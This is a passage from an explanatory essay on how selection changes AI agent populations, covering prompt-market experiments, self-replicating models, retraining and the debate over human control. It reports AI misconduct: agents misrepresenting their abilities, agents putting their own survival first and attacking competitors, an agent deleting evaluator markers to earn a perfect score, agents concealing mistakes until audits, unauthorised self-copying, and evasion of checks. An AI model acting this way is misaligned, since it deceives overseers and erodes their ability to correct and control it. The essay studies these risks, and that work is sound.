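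An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. Sonnet 4.6 then created a replacement by rewriting, "with variation", the prompt of an agent picked at random from the five most profitable. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor Sonnet 4.6 had access to the payment rules, so no agent could have worked out what the market rewarded and planned accordingly.

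The researchers also ran a neutral version with no money. In each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen survivors. This kept variation and heredity but removed selection. They ran each version ten times.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Agents replaced per round | Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 |
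|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 | 6.7 |

The fall to 10% is the most interesting result because accuracy had no price in that market. Accuracy fell because it and length are correlated traits, so prompts that change one tend to change the other. Sonnet 4.6 gets more sums right when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, and it was nearly as strong in the neutral runs.

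Biologists extend the breeder's equation to cover such cases. If selection acts only on trait 1, the average of trait 2 changes by

Δz̄₂ = G₁₂ × β₁

where β₁ is the strength and direction of selection on trait 1, and G₁₂ is the heritable covariance between the two traits. In the token market β₁ was negative, since shorter answers saved money, and G₁₂ was positive, so accuracy fell. The surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

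Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about this link. An operator who cuts costs on a more complicated job may not know what else will change. If nobody checks the answers, the agents that do the worst work could spread most.

### How many generations are 25 rounds?

One way to define a generation is the time it takes to replace as many agents as the population contains. The ten runs with fines had 386 agents in total, including 200 founders. The other 186 were replacements, which is 18.6 per run, or 0.9 generations. By the same count, the token market and the neutral runs each had about 2.4 generations. In human terms, 0.9 generations is 25 years and 2.4 generations is 65 years.

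The payment rules explain the difference. Under the rules that fine errors, an agent breaks even when 80% of its answers are right. At the starting accuracy of 37%, the average agent lost 215 units a round and went bankrupt after about five rounds. By the end, it was earning 70 units a round, so few agents were still leaving. In the token market, the average agent lost 209 units a round at the start and was still losing 60 at the end, so bankruptcies continued.

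Pilgrim and colleagues don't report how long the runs took. If the agents answered in parallel at 100 tokens per second, each round would take about five seconds, and a full run, including rewriting the prompts, could finish within a few minutes.

This is far faster than the gradual selection seen in human genes. In the market with fines, the odds of a correct answer rose 27-fold in one generation. A gene variant with a 5% advantage per generation would need about 67 generations for the same rise in its odds. But selection here was closer to Belyaev's fox breeding, since only the top quarter of the population could reproduce. The founders also differed from the start, because each had its own rewrite of the original prompt. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder.

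### What the neutral runs show

Accuracy in the neutral runs rose from 38% to 67% even though correct answers brought no advantage. One explanation is mutation bias, where the process that creates variants tends to push a trait in one direction. For example, Sonnet 4.6 may tend to add instructions when it rewrites a prompt, and those instructions may lead agents to work more carefully.

The rise of 29 percentage points was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running twelve tests (p = 0.117, compared with 0.039 before the correction). With only ten runs, a real rise of that size can easily fail to reach significance, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out some bias.

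Final accuracy was 94% in the market with fines and 67% in the neutral runs, which had no selection, a significant difference (p = 0.041). In the token market, accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral level, so selection there outweighed any tendency of rewriting to improve accuracy. Answers also grew longer in the market with fines, but they were not significantly longer than in the neutral runs, so selection may not have caused that change.

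The neutral runs probably overstate the bias in the market with fines, because they had more than twice as many rewrites. If bias grows in proportion to the number of rewrites, it would account for about 11 of the 57 points gained in that market. Selection and chance would account for the rest.

### Cooperation over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied cooperation, a trait that depends on what other agents do. Twelve agents played a game in which one agent can give up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but each agent gains by keeping what it has. Agents could see some of what their partner had done in earlier rounds, but never met the same partner twice.

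After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own versions, and this continued for ten generations. Each new generation replaced only half the agents, so the population turned over about 4.5 times. One run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $10.

Averaged over five runs, cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly improved with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined with GPT-4o. Two of the five Claude runs failed. First-generation agents in those runs gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the runs that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may collapse if it starts below some threshold.

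Something other than selection could explain these trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If Claude tends to make any strategy it rewrites more generous, cooperation could rise without selection. Vallinder and Hughes say a proper test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed set of other agents, which they hadn't done.

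Unlike the agents in Pilgrim's markets, these agents also knew their aim and that the best-performing half would survive, so they could reason about how to win. Some of what they passed on was useless, though. One tenth-generation Claude strategy called for increasing donations in the last 14% of rounds, although agents didn't know how many rounds there would be.

The researchers also let agents spend resources to take resources away from others. Claude agents rarely used this option, and average resources rose. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters, which left the whole group poorer. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences between models in a game where agents share a limited resource and learn from better-off peers.

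### Two thousand rounds of imitation

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ran far longer simulations by having language models write the agents' strategies in advance. Three models wrote strategies for three games about shared resources, with instructions to favour the group for half of the strategies and to be selfish for the other half. The models then turned each strategy into a short computer program that could play without further calls to a model.

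The population was 512 simulated users. Each one had a model and an attitude, collective or selfish, which gave six possible types. In every round, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's type. The chance of copying was

1 / (1 + e^−(π₂ − π₁))

where π₁ is the user's own score and π₂ is the other's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal scores copied each other half the time, so 2,000 rounds amount to about 1,000 replacements of the whole population, or 27,000 years in human generations.

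The formula makes selection fairly gentle. If one type scores 0.1 more than another, its odds grow by about 5% per round, as in the earlier gene variant example. Differences of that size therefore had more than enough time to take full effect in 2,000 rounds. Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and averaged the last 100 rounds.

| Game | Group-minded users, in groups of 4 | Group-minded users, in groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
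|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a public fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare ranges from 0% for the worst possible total result to 100% for the best. In groups of 64, selfish types took over in all three games and left nearly everyone badly off. Each user copied whoever was doing better, without trying to make the group poorer.

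Mutation bias can't explain this result. Mutations switched attitudes at random, so in a mostly selfish population they tended to bring back group-minded users.

The 2,000 rounds could not produce a new kind of strategy, because every program came from a pool written before the simulation began. Selection could only change how common the six types were. Willis and colleagues also say their model shows where imitation leads, but not how long a real population would take to get there.

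### Notes that outlast their authors

In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave agents no memory and almost no instructions. Three agents shared a text store for 100 cycles, and each cycle began with fresh copies that knew only what they could read in the store or in their messages. Jones and Hauert prompted them to be curious and creative, and to "Explore and play!" Stored text gradually decayed into random characters, and the software deleted it after about 16 cycles.

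Agents therefore had to write a phrase again at least six times for it to last the whole run. Some invented names survived for nearly all 100 cycles. Agents also developed different ways of managing the store, such as adding everything to a few long files or writing a set of short summaries each cycle. Across ten runs, they produced between 75,000 and 149,000 words each, with recurring themes and invented worlds.

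Nobody had asked for these worlds or methods, so they are a reasonable example of undesigned culture. It is less clear whether they evolved by selection. All three agents restarted every cycle regardless of how well they had done, so any selection acted on pieces of text, which survived when agents chose to rewrite them. Jones and Hauert also did no runs without decay, so they can't tell whether decay caused the agents to keep rewriting their ideas.

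Some ideas probably came from the models' training. To separate these from ideas that developed during a run, Jones and Hauert looked for terms that appeared in more than one run. If separate populations come up with the same name, the name more likely reflects what the model tends to write anyway.

### Language models that reproduce

In all these experiments with language models, the weights stayed fixed. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), the models themselves reproduce. Each very small model writes out a program of about 1,800 characters, which serves as its genome. Running the program builds a new model and trains it to write the same program. Any mistakes the parent makes while writing the program become mutations.

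Hintze followed one line for three generations. In each, between 14 and 15 of the 20 offspring genomes were exact copies, and all the mutations were fatal, because nearly any change to the code broke it. He then added comments, which the computer ignores, to the program. A mutation in a comment passed to all 20 children of the model that carried it, showing that harmless changes could be inherited.

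Under selection, these models became better at reproducing, adapted to narrow niches, and evolved lower mutation rates. A model that copies its genome more accurately has fewer dead offspring, so accuracy spreads even if nobody rewards it directly. Unlike any living organism, such a model can reduce its copying errors to zero, after which its descendants stop evolving.

Hintze's models had at most about 1.2 million weights. He also tried training a new model on the output of a real language model with 600 million weights. The new model copied the genome almost exactly but learned only part of the original model's knowledge, and producing it took billions of tokens and days of computing. He concludes that reproducing large models this way still takes too much computing.

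### Old behaviour spreads quickly

The table puts the experiments on one scale by counting how many times the population, or the model in a single line, was replaced.

| Experiment | What passed on | Generations | Same number of human generations | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues, Avida | Program instructions | 15,873 | 427,000 years | About a day, at 5 seconds per generation |
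| OpenAI Five | Weights, altered by engineers | About 20 | 540 years | 10 months |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, fines | System prompt | 0.9 | 25 years | Minutes, if run in parallel |
| Pilgrim and colleagues, token charge | System prompt | 2.4 | 65 years | Minutes, if run in parallel |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Written strategy | 4.5 | 120 years | Not published |
| Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and attitude | About 1,000 | 27,000 years | Not published |
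| Hintze, single line | Program that trains the next model | 3 | 80 years | Not known |

Prompts and strategies changed behaviour within a few generations because the model could already do everything that selection favoured. Before the experiment started, Sonnet 4.6 could already either work through a sum or guess the answer. A few words in its prompt determined which it did, so no rare mutation was needed. In Avida, however, the programs had to build EQU from parts, and more than half the populations hadn't done so after nearly 16,000 generations.

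An AI population could therefore change its manners, honesty or willingness to cooperate very quickly, if the model is already capable of both the old behaviour and the new. We can't infer much from the speed of these experiments about how long it would take to evolve an ability the model lacks.

### Has anything new evolved?

To show that agents evolved a new ability, researchers would have to show that the original model couldn't do the same thing with a good prompt. Pilgrim's accurate agents don't meet this standard, because anyone could have asked Sonnet 4.6 to show its working. The complicated strategies in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment are better candidates, but a model might write one on its first attempt if asked for enough detail.

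Goals that nobody designed are harder to recognise. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which agents competing for contracts came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more work. Those agents rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on their results, so they could have chosen deception to win. That is worrying, but it is a different process from blind selection among variants.

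*OpenLife* (2026) cites a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which agents facing scarcity sometimes put their own survival before their assigned tasks and attacked competitors. *OpenLife* suggests that this tendency toward self-preservation may already be latent in language models. If so, selection could make it more common within a few generations but would not have created it.

Researchers can use the Price equation to separate the effect of selection (its covariance term) from mutation bias (part of its other term). Suppose a population averages 50% accuracy, the agents chosen as parents average 60%, and their offspring average 65%. If the offspring replace the whole population, selection contributed 10 points and rewriting their prompts contributed 5. Researchers would need to test each prompt on many questions to measure this reliably, because an agent may become a parent through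 a few lucky answers.

A lasting goal should also survive a change in incentives. One test would be to move the agents that calculated silently in the token market to the market that fines errors. If accuracy recovered within a generation or two, their silence would have been a response to incentives, not a goal of their own. Pilgrim and colleagues never moved a population between markets. In their experiment, the evolved behaviour depended entirely on the prompt, so an operator could end it by deleting a few lines of text.

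## What slows AI evolution down when the machines are fast?

Waiting slows AI evolution most, because a faster model doesn't make customers reply sooner, cell cultures grow faster, or companies find out sooner whether an agent's work was any good. A population can also run short of variation for selection to act on. By retraining a model, developers can undo what its lineage has acquired. They can also delay training its successor.

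### A job that is mostly thinking

Amdahl's law, which earlier gave the benefit of dividing a job among many copies, also gives the benefit of making each copy faster. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a job and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for other people. An agent that thinks 100 times as fast needs 5.4 minutes for the thinking but still waits an hour. It finishes in about 65 minutes, roughly nine times as fast as the person. Even if the thinking took no time, the hour of waiting would limit the speedup to ten times.

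| Share of the job that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 12 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 50 | 100 |

When half of a job is waiting, going from 12 times human speed to 100 times gets it done only about 7% sooner.

Waiting for results slows a lineage's evolution, because nobody can choose the parents of the next generation until the results for the current one arrive. It doesn't have to reduce how much a company gets done, since an agent can do other work while it waits.

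### Waiting for people, software and experiments

A lineage of agent instructions could pass through 12,000 generations a year if each took 43 minutes. If a person has to approve every new version and approves one a day, the number falls to 365, even with a faster model.

Ordinary software also slows agents down. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an early 2026 blog post from 01.me, compares agents and people at operating desktop programs with a mouse and menus. On OSWorld, a standard test of this skill, the best agent succeeded at 72.7% of tasks and people at 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and late steps in a task could take three times as long as early ones. The post concludes that agents were no faster than people at such work. This delay is probably temporary, since newer models finish sooner and companies can let agents call a program's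 functions directly.

Physical experiments are harder to hurry. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five AI researchers. One pointed out that robotics is already short of real-world data, and that work on protein folding or fusion reactors needs such data to confirm its results. The data would still come in slowly however many copies were thinking about these problems. The researcher suggested using the extra thinking to build laboratories that return results faster. That would help with some experiments, but testing whether a drug prevents relapse within a year would still take a year.

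### Traits that take months to judge

The value of some traits becomes clear so late that evaluation takes up nearly the whole generation. If an operator needs six months to judge a new version, the lineage goes through about two generations a year, whether producing that version took ten days of training or two minutes of editing.

Selection continues in the meantime, because operators still choose between agents using whatever results they have. For example, an auditor might check the work of bookkeeping agents once a year. Agents that hide their mistakes look better until the audit, so selection favors concealment every week but can favor honesty only after the audit. If hiding mistakes gives agents a 5% advantage in each weekly generation, the odds that an agent hides mistakes grow 11-fold over 50 weeks, enough to take such agents from 1% of the population to 10%.

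An operator can avoid the wait by using a quick test to choose agents, if the test predicts their long-term results. Suppose each generation chosen by a one-day test gains 30% as much in six-month performance as a generation chosen by six-month performance itself. The quick test allows 365 generations a year instead of two, so six-month performance would still improve about 55 times as fast.

The quick test may measure slightly the wrong thing. In Lo and Zhao's model of adaptation, each agent chooses between two actions, only one of which pays off in any generation. A lineage does best when the share of its members choosing an action matches how often that action pays off. In their main example, the best share for one action shifts from 40% to 60%, and one agent in 10,000 already behaves in the new way.

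Suppose the test that guides the other agents' learning wrongly sets its target at 55%. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, those agents would get close to 55% within about six generations and stay there. Only natural selection could then move the population to the correct value, and the lineage that had it from the start would need about 2,200 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to 90% of the population. Testing more variants would only get the other agents to 55% sooner.

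Lo and Zhao also describe a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. One descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that its evaluators used to detect made-up tool use.

### A million copies of one parent

Selection needs inherited differences to choose between, and a million copies of one model have none in their weights. Effective population size puts a number on this. In an idealised asexual population of *N* individuals, two members picked at random share a parent with probability 1/*N*. For a real population, we can work backwards from that probability:

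Nₑ = 1 / (probability that two members share a parent)

If an operator starts a million copies from the same file of weights, any two of them have the same parent, so the effective size is 1. If three versions of a model serve 90%, 5% and 5% of customers, the probability that two randomly chosen customers are served by the same version is 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05², or 0.815. The effective size is the inverse of that probability, about 1.2. Geneticists usually estimate the effective size of the human population at about 10,000, based on how much people's DNA differs.

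Making more copies doesn't create new variants either. A child inherits about six billion letters of DNA, of which about 60 are new mutations (one per 100 million letters), while a copy of a model normally has none. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. They count most computer viruses as only a marginal case of evolution, because the viruses multiply without varying. They are also unsure whether mutations in AI systems will come mainly from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. At present, nearly all the variation between models comes from designers.

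Instructions and notes vary much more than weights do. If a thousand customers each write their own instructions for the same model, the operator has up to a thousand different parents to choose from for the next version. The effective population size is then 1 for weights but may be in the hundreds for instructions.

### What retraining erases

When a developer replaces a model, the new model may lose much of what the lineage had acquired. If the developer trains it from scratch, the old model's habits return only if the new training data or method produces them again. Training the old model further keeps most of its weights, but developers often do this to remove habits they dislike.

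Suppose selection moves a trait by an amount *d* between one retraining and the next, and each retraining keeps a share *r* of all the change so far. The trait then rises towards a ceiling of

d / (1 − r)

If each retraining keeps a fifth of a trait's accumulated change, the trait never moves more than 1.25 times the gain from one interval between retrainings. If each keeps nine tenths, the limit is ten times that gain. So a lineage can pass through many generations in a year without getting far from where it started.

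This limit slows the evolution of weights more than that of text. Anthropic's Opus models came out 71 days apart on average, and a lineage of instructions with a 43-minute generation could pass through about 2,400 generations in that time. A trait with a 5% advantage needs only about 400 generations to spread. The instruction files also carry over to the new model, although it may respond to them differently.

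Retraining can also make a trait more permanent. If the developer trains the next model on records of the most successful agents, behaviour that began as a line in a prompt can become part of the weights. Deleting the prompt would then no longer remove the behaviour.

### Tests compete for chips

An operator with enough chips can test all the variants in a generation at once. With too few chips, they have to take turns.

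In Lo and Zhao's figures, agents that test one variant of themselves per generation need 6.2 generations to recover 99% of the growth they lost when conditions changed, while those that test ten need 3.9. If the ten tests run in parallel, the agents running them recover 37% sooner. If the tests run one after another, and each takes as long as the rest of the generation, a generation lasts 11 units of time with ten tests and 2 with one. Recovery then takes about 43 units with ten tests per generation and about 12 with one.

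In the same example, each variant can close at most half of the remaining gap. Even if testing used no resources, trying an unlimited number of variants would therefore make long-run adaptation less than twice as fast as trying one.

Operators also need their chips to serve customers and train models. According to 01.me, the tightest limit on chip supply is advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, and this limit will likely last until about 2029 to 2031. The site also reports that new power plants take two to ten years to build.

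### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI research is a good place to look for these delays, because AI companies use their own models heavily and want successors quickly.

The researchers Forethought interviewed considered a company with 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would give the company 900 times as much labour, but they estimated that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same range if we treat the extra labour as extra speed and assume that between 5% and 50% of the work gets no faster. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run.

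The researchers also saw ways to get more out of the same chips. AI copies could watch every experiment without tiring, stop failing ones early and catch subtle design mistakes. Small experiments would gain most, since they mainly require time to write the code. But some methods work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2.

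One of the researchers noted that prompting and fine-tuning use little computing, so abundant labour could produce many more specialised models. Chips therefore limit evolution least in the kinds of inheritance that already have the shortest generations.

These are the opinions of five people from Forethought's network, interviewed in March 2024, when models could do far less research on their own. OpenAI has since published measurements, reporting in September 2026 that its research organisation ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure counts the hours agents run, whether or not those hours lead to discoveries.

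OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) comes closer to measuring results. It estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If the successful tasks had taken people no time and the rest had taken as long as they would without agents, staff would have finished the whole set 1.9 times as fast in October and 1.3 times as fast in March. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to hand over the tasks and check the results.

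Success also varied widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that required complex code to run models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. A project that needs both kinds of work would move only as fast as people could do the part the agents can't.

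Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress as of October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

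Less than two months later, Kavukcuoglu said that AI's help was a major factor in the lab's progress. Both statements may be true, since AI help might have increased sharply in between, or it might have kept progress steady while further gains became harder to find. He gave no figure for the effect, so Google's October measurement is the stronger evidence. It suggests that writing code faster had not yet shortened the time between model generations by much.

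### A delay by choice

Developers can also slow a lineage deliberately. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said no incident had prompted it. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

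If every model trained from scratch waited an extra six weeks, a generation would take 172 days instead of 130, and a lineage would pass through 2.1 generations a year instead of 2.8. Adding a 14-day wait to every 20-day round of further training would have a larger effect, cutting generations a year from 18 to 11.

One company's pause delays the field much less. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the pause, and the pause doesn't bind its competitors.

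Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This keeps a new model from spreading among customers, but the company could still build a successor from it, so new generations may continue during the pause.

### Who controls the copying?

Most of these delays depend on people deciding which systems to test, copy and retrain. Hendrycks's 2023 paper began an ongoing dispute over how long this will remain true and how much safety it provides.

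Hendrycks treats competition between AI developers as a form of natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich summarise his reasoning, evolution usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism arises only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or when others return favours. Hendrycks doubts those circumstances will hold between people and far more capable AIs. He sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because both satisfy Lewontin's conditions.

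Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose *Evolvable AI* appeared in the journal PNAS in April 2026, argue that AI evolution can be faster than biological evolution. AI systems can pass on what they learn, new variants can aim at a goal instead of arising by chance, and one system can borrow working components from another. Lo and Zhao's example shows how much the first two could matter:

| How the population adapts | Generations to recover 99% of lost growth | Time at 20 days per generation |
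|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | 8 years |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 | 14 months |
| The same, with one self-generated variant tested per generation | 6.2 | 4 months |

In the middle row, each generation of agents closes a tenth of the remaining gap by learning. The table shows the best case for the shortcuts, in which learning and search always move in the right direction.

Boudry and Friederich draw a different conclusion from the same features. If developers borrow freely from one another, lines of descent mix and selection between them has less effect. Designers who understand a system can also make large changes at once instead of many small ones. In their view, this makes the process less Darwinian, so there is less reason to expect the usual results of Darwinian evolution, including selfishness. This is compatible with the claim about speed, because AI systems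 may change faster than living things precisely because their changes depend less on selection.

Boudry and Friederich compare present AI systems to domesticated animals. On the usual definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI developers have more control because they decide which models to build, copy and withdraw. GPT-4 did not compete in the wild and produce GPT-5 as an altered copy of itself. Developers can therefore select for docility, as dog breeders did, but Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

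In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that people bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect whether anyone can control them, while AI developers select for intelligence, which may affect control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess computers are no harder to control after decades of programmers making them stronger. But this is weak evidence about agents that can run code and spend money, because a chess program can only choose moves.

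They also disagree about how many people have to be in control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and hobbyists, customers and criminals all favour different versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders with no common plan. He thinks such varied demands make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same direction. This is a reasonable argument against one uniform kind of selfish AI, but a weaker one against selfish AI evolving within particular groups. If just one group of users rewards agents for evading filters, agents that do so can spread there.

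Boudry also writes that a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to be programmed in or arise from "thousands of generations of blind selection". For models retrained every 20 days, 3,000 generations would take 164 years. A lineage of instructions with a new generation every 43 minutes could go through 3,000 in three months, if nobody had to approve the versions and each needed only one short test. So this part of his reassurance depends on whether a lineage passes on its traits through retraining or through instructions.

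In July 2026, Müller and colleagues replied to a shorter version of his argument that Boudry had published in PNAS. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts their point that breeders can judge AI systems only by behaviour, but says that animal breeders had the same problem for thousands of years because they knew nothing about genes. Darwin noted this limitation in *On the Origin of Species*, where he wrote that "man can act only on external and visible characters", whereas nature can act on every internal organ. However, a dog can't recognise a breeder's test and behave differently during it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a selfish AI that understood the test could hide its motives, but they object that this explanation assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain.

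Boudry also argues, following the AI researcher Eric Drexler, that developers select parameters, designs and training methods, so no whole system faces pressure to survive. That describes how companies usually train models, but it doesn't fit the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, where agents could go bankrupt.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation. An exact copy isn't a new generation, so this is not yet evolution, as they acknowledge. But a system that can copy itself can multiply without a developer deciding that it should. If its copies also varied in ways that affected how many further copies they made, it would meet all the conditions for selection outside human control. Boudry considers it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape human control in this way and supports a ban on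 releasing self-replicating agents.

To tell when a system is getting close to this point, Rana and Singh suggest checking whether it can start new copies, whether its memory or code persists, whether it can change what it passes on, whether anything favours some versions over others, and whether it has access to outside tools or computers. They also want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each agent's ancestry and to forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own.

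### Does a breeder slow evolution or steer it?

When people want a trait and can measure it quickly, selecting for it makes it spread faster, so human control doesn't make evolution slow. Belyaev's foxes became tame within decades because he let only the tamest few breed. A company that copies only its best agent selects even more strictly.

People slow evolution down when they try to prevent a trait. Boudry notes that AI companies respond to apparent deception by retraining their models and selecting against deception in later releases. How well this works depends on how often people check for the trait relative to how fast the lineage reproduces. The table shows what share of carriers people must remove at each check to stop an unwanted trait with a 5% advantage per generation from spreading.

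| Generations between checks | Growth in the trait's odds | Share of carriers to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05-fold | 5% |
| 20 | 2.7-fold | 62% |
| 168 (one per hour, checked weekly) | 3,600-fold | 99.97% |

A company that checks its agents every week can control a lineage with weekly generations fairly easily, but it needs a nearly perfect test to control one with hourly generations. It could also check more often, or require every new version to pass a check before anyone copies it. That requirement would slow the lineage to the speed of the checks.

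Over many generations, the checks also select for versions that are harder to detect, because the carriers that remain are the ones the test failed to catch. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics. Boudry agrees that attempts to wipe out escaped AI systems would have this effect, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won for good after decades. That comparison depends on defenders keeping up, and today's antivirus makers mostly face viruses that change only when people redesign them.
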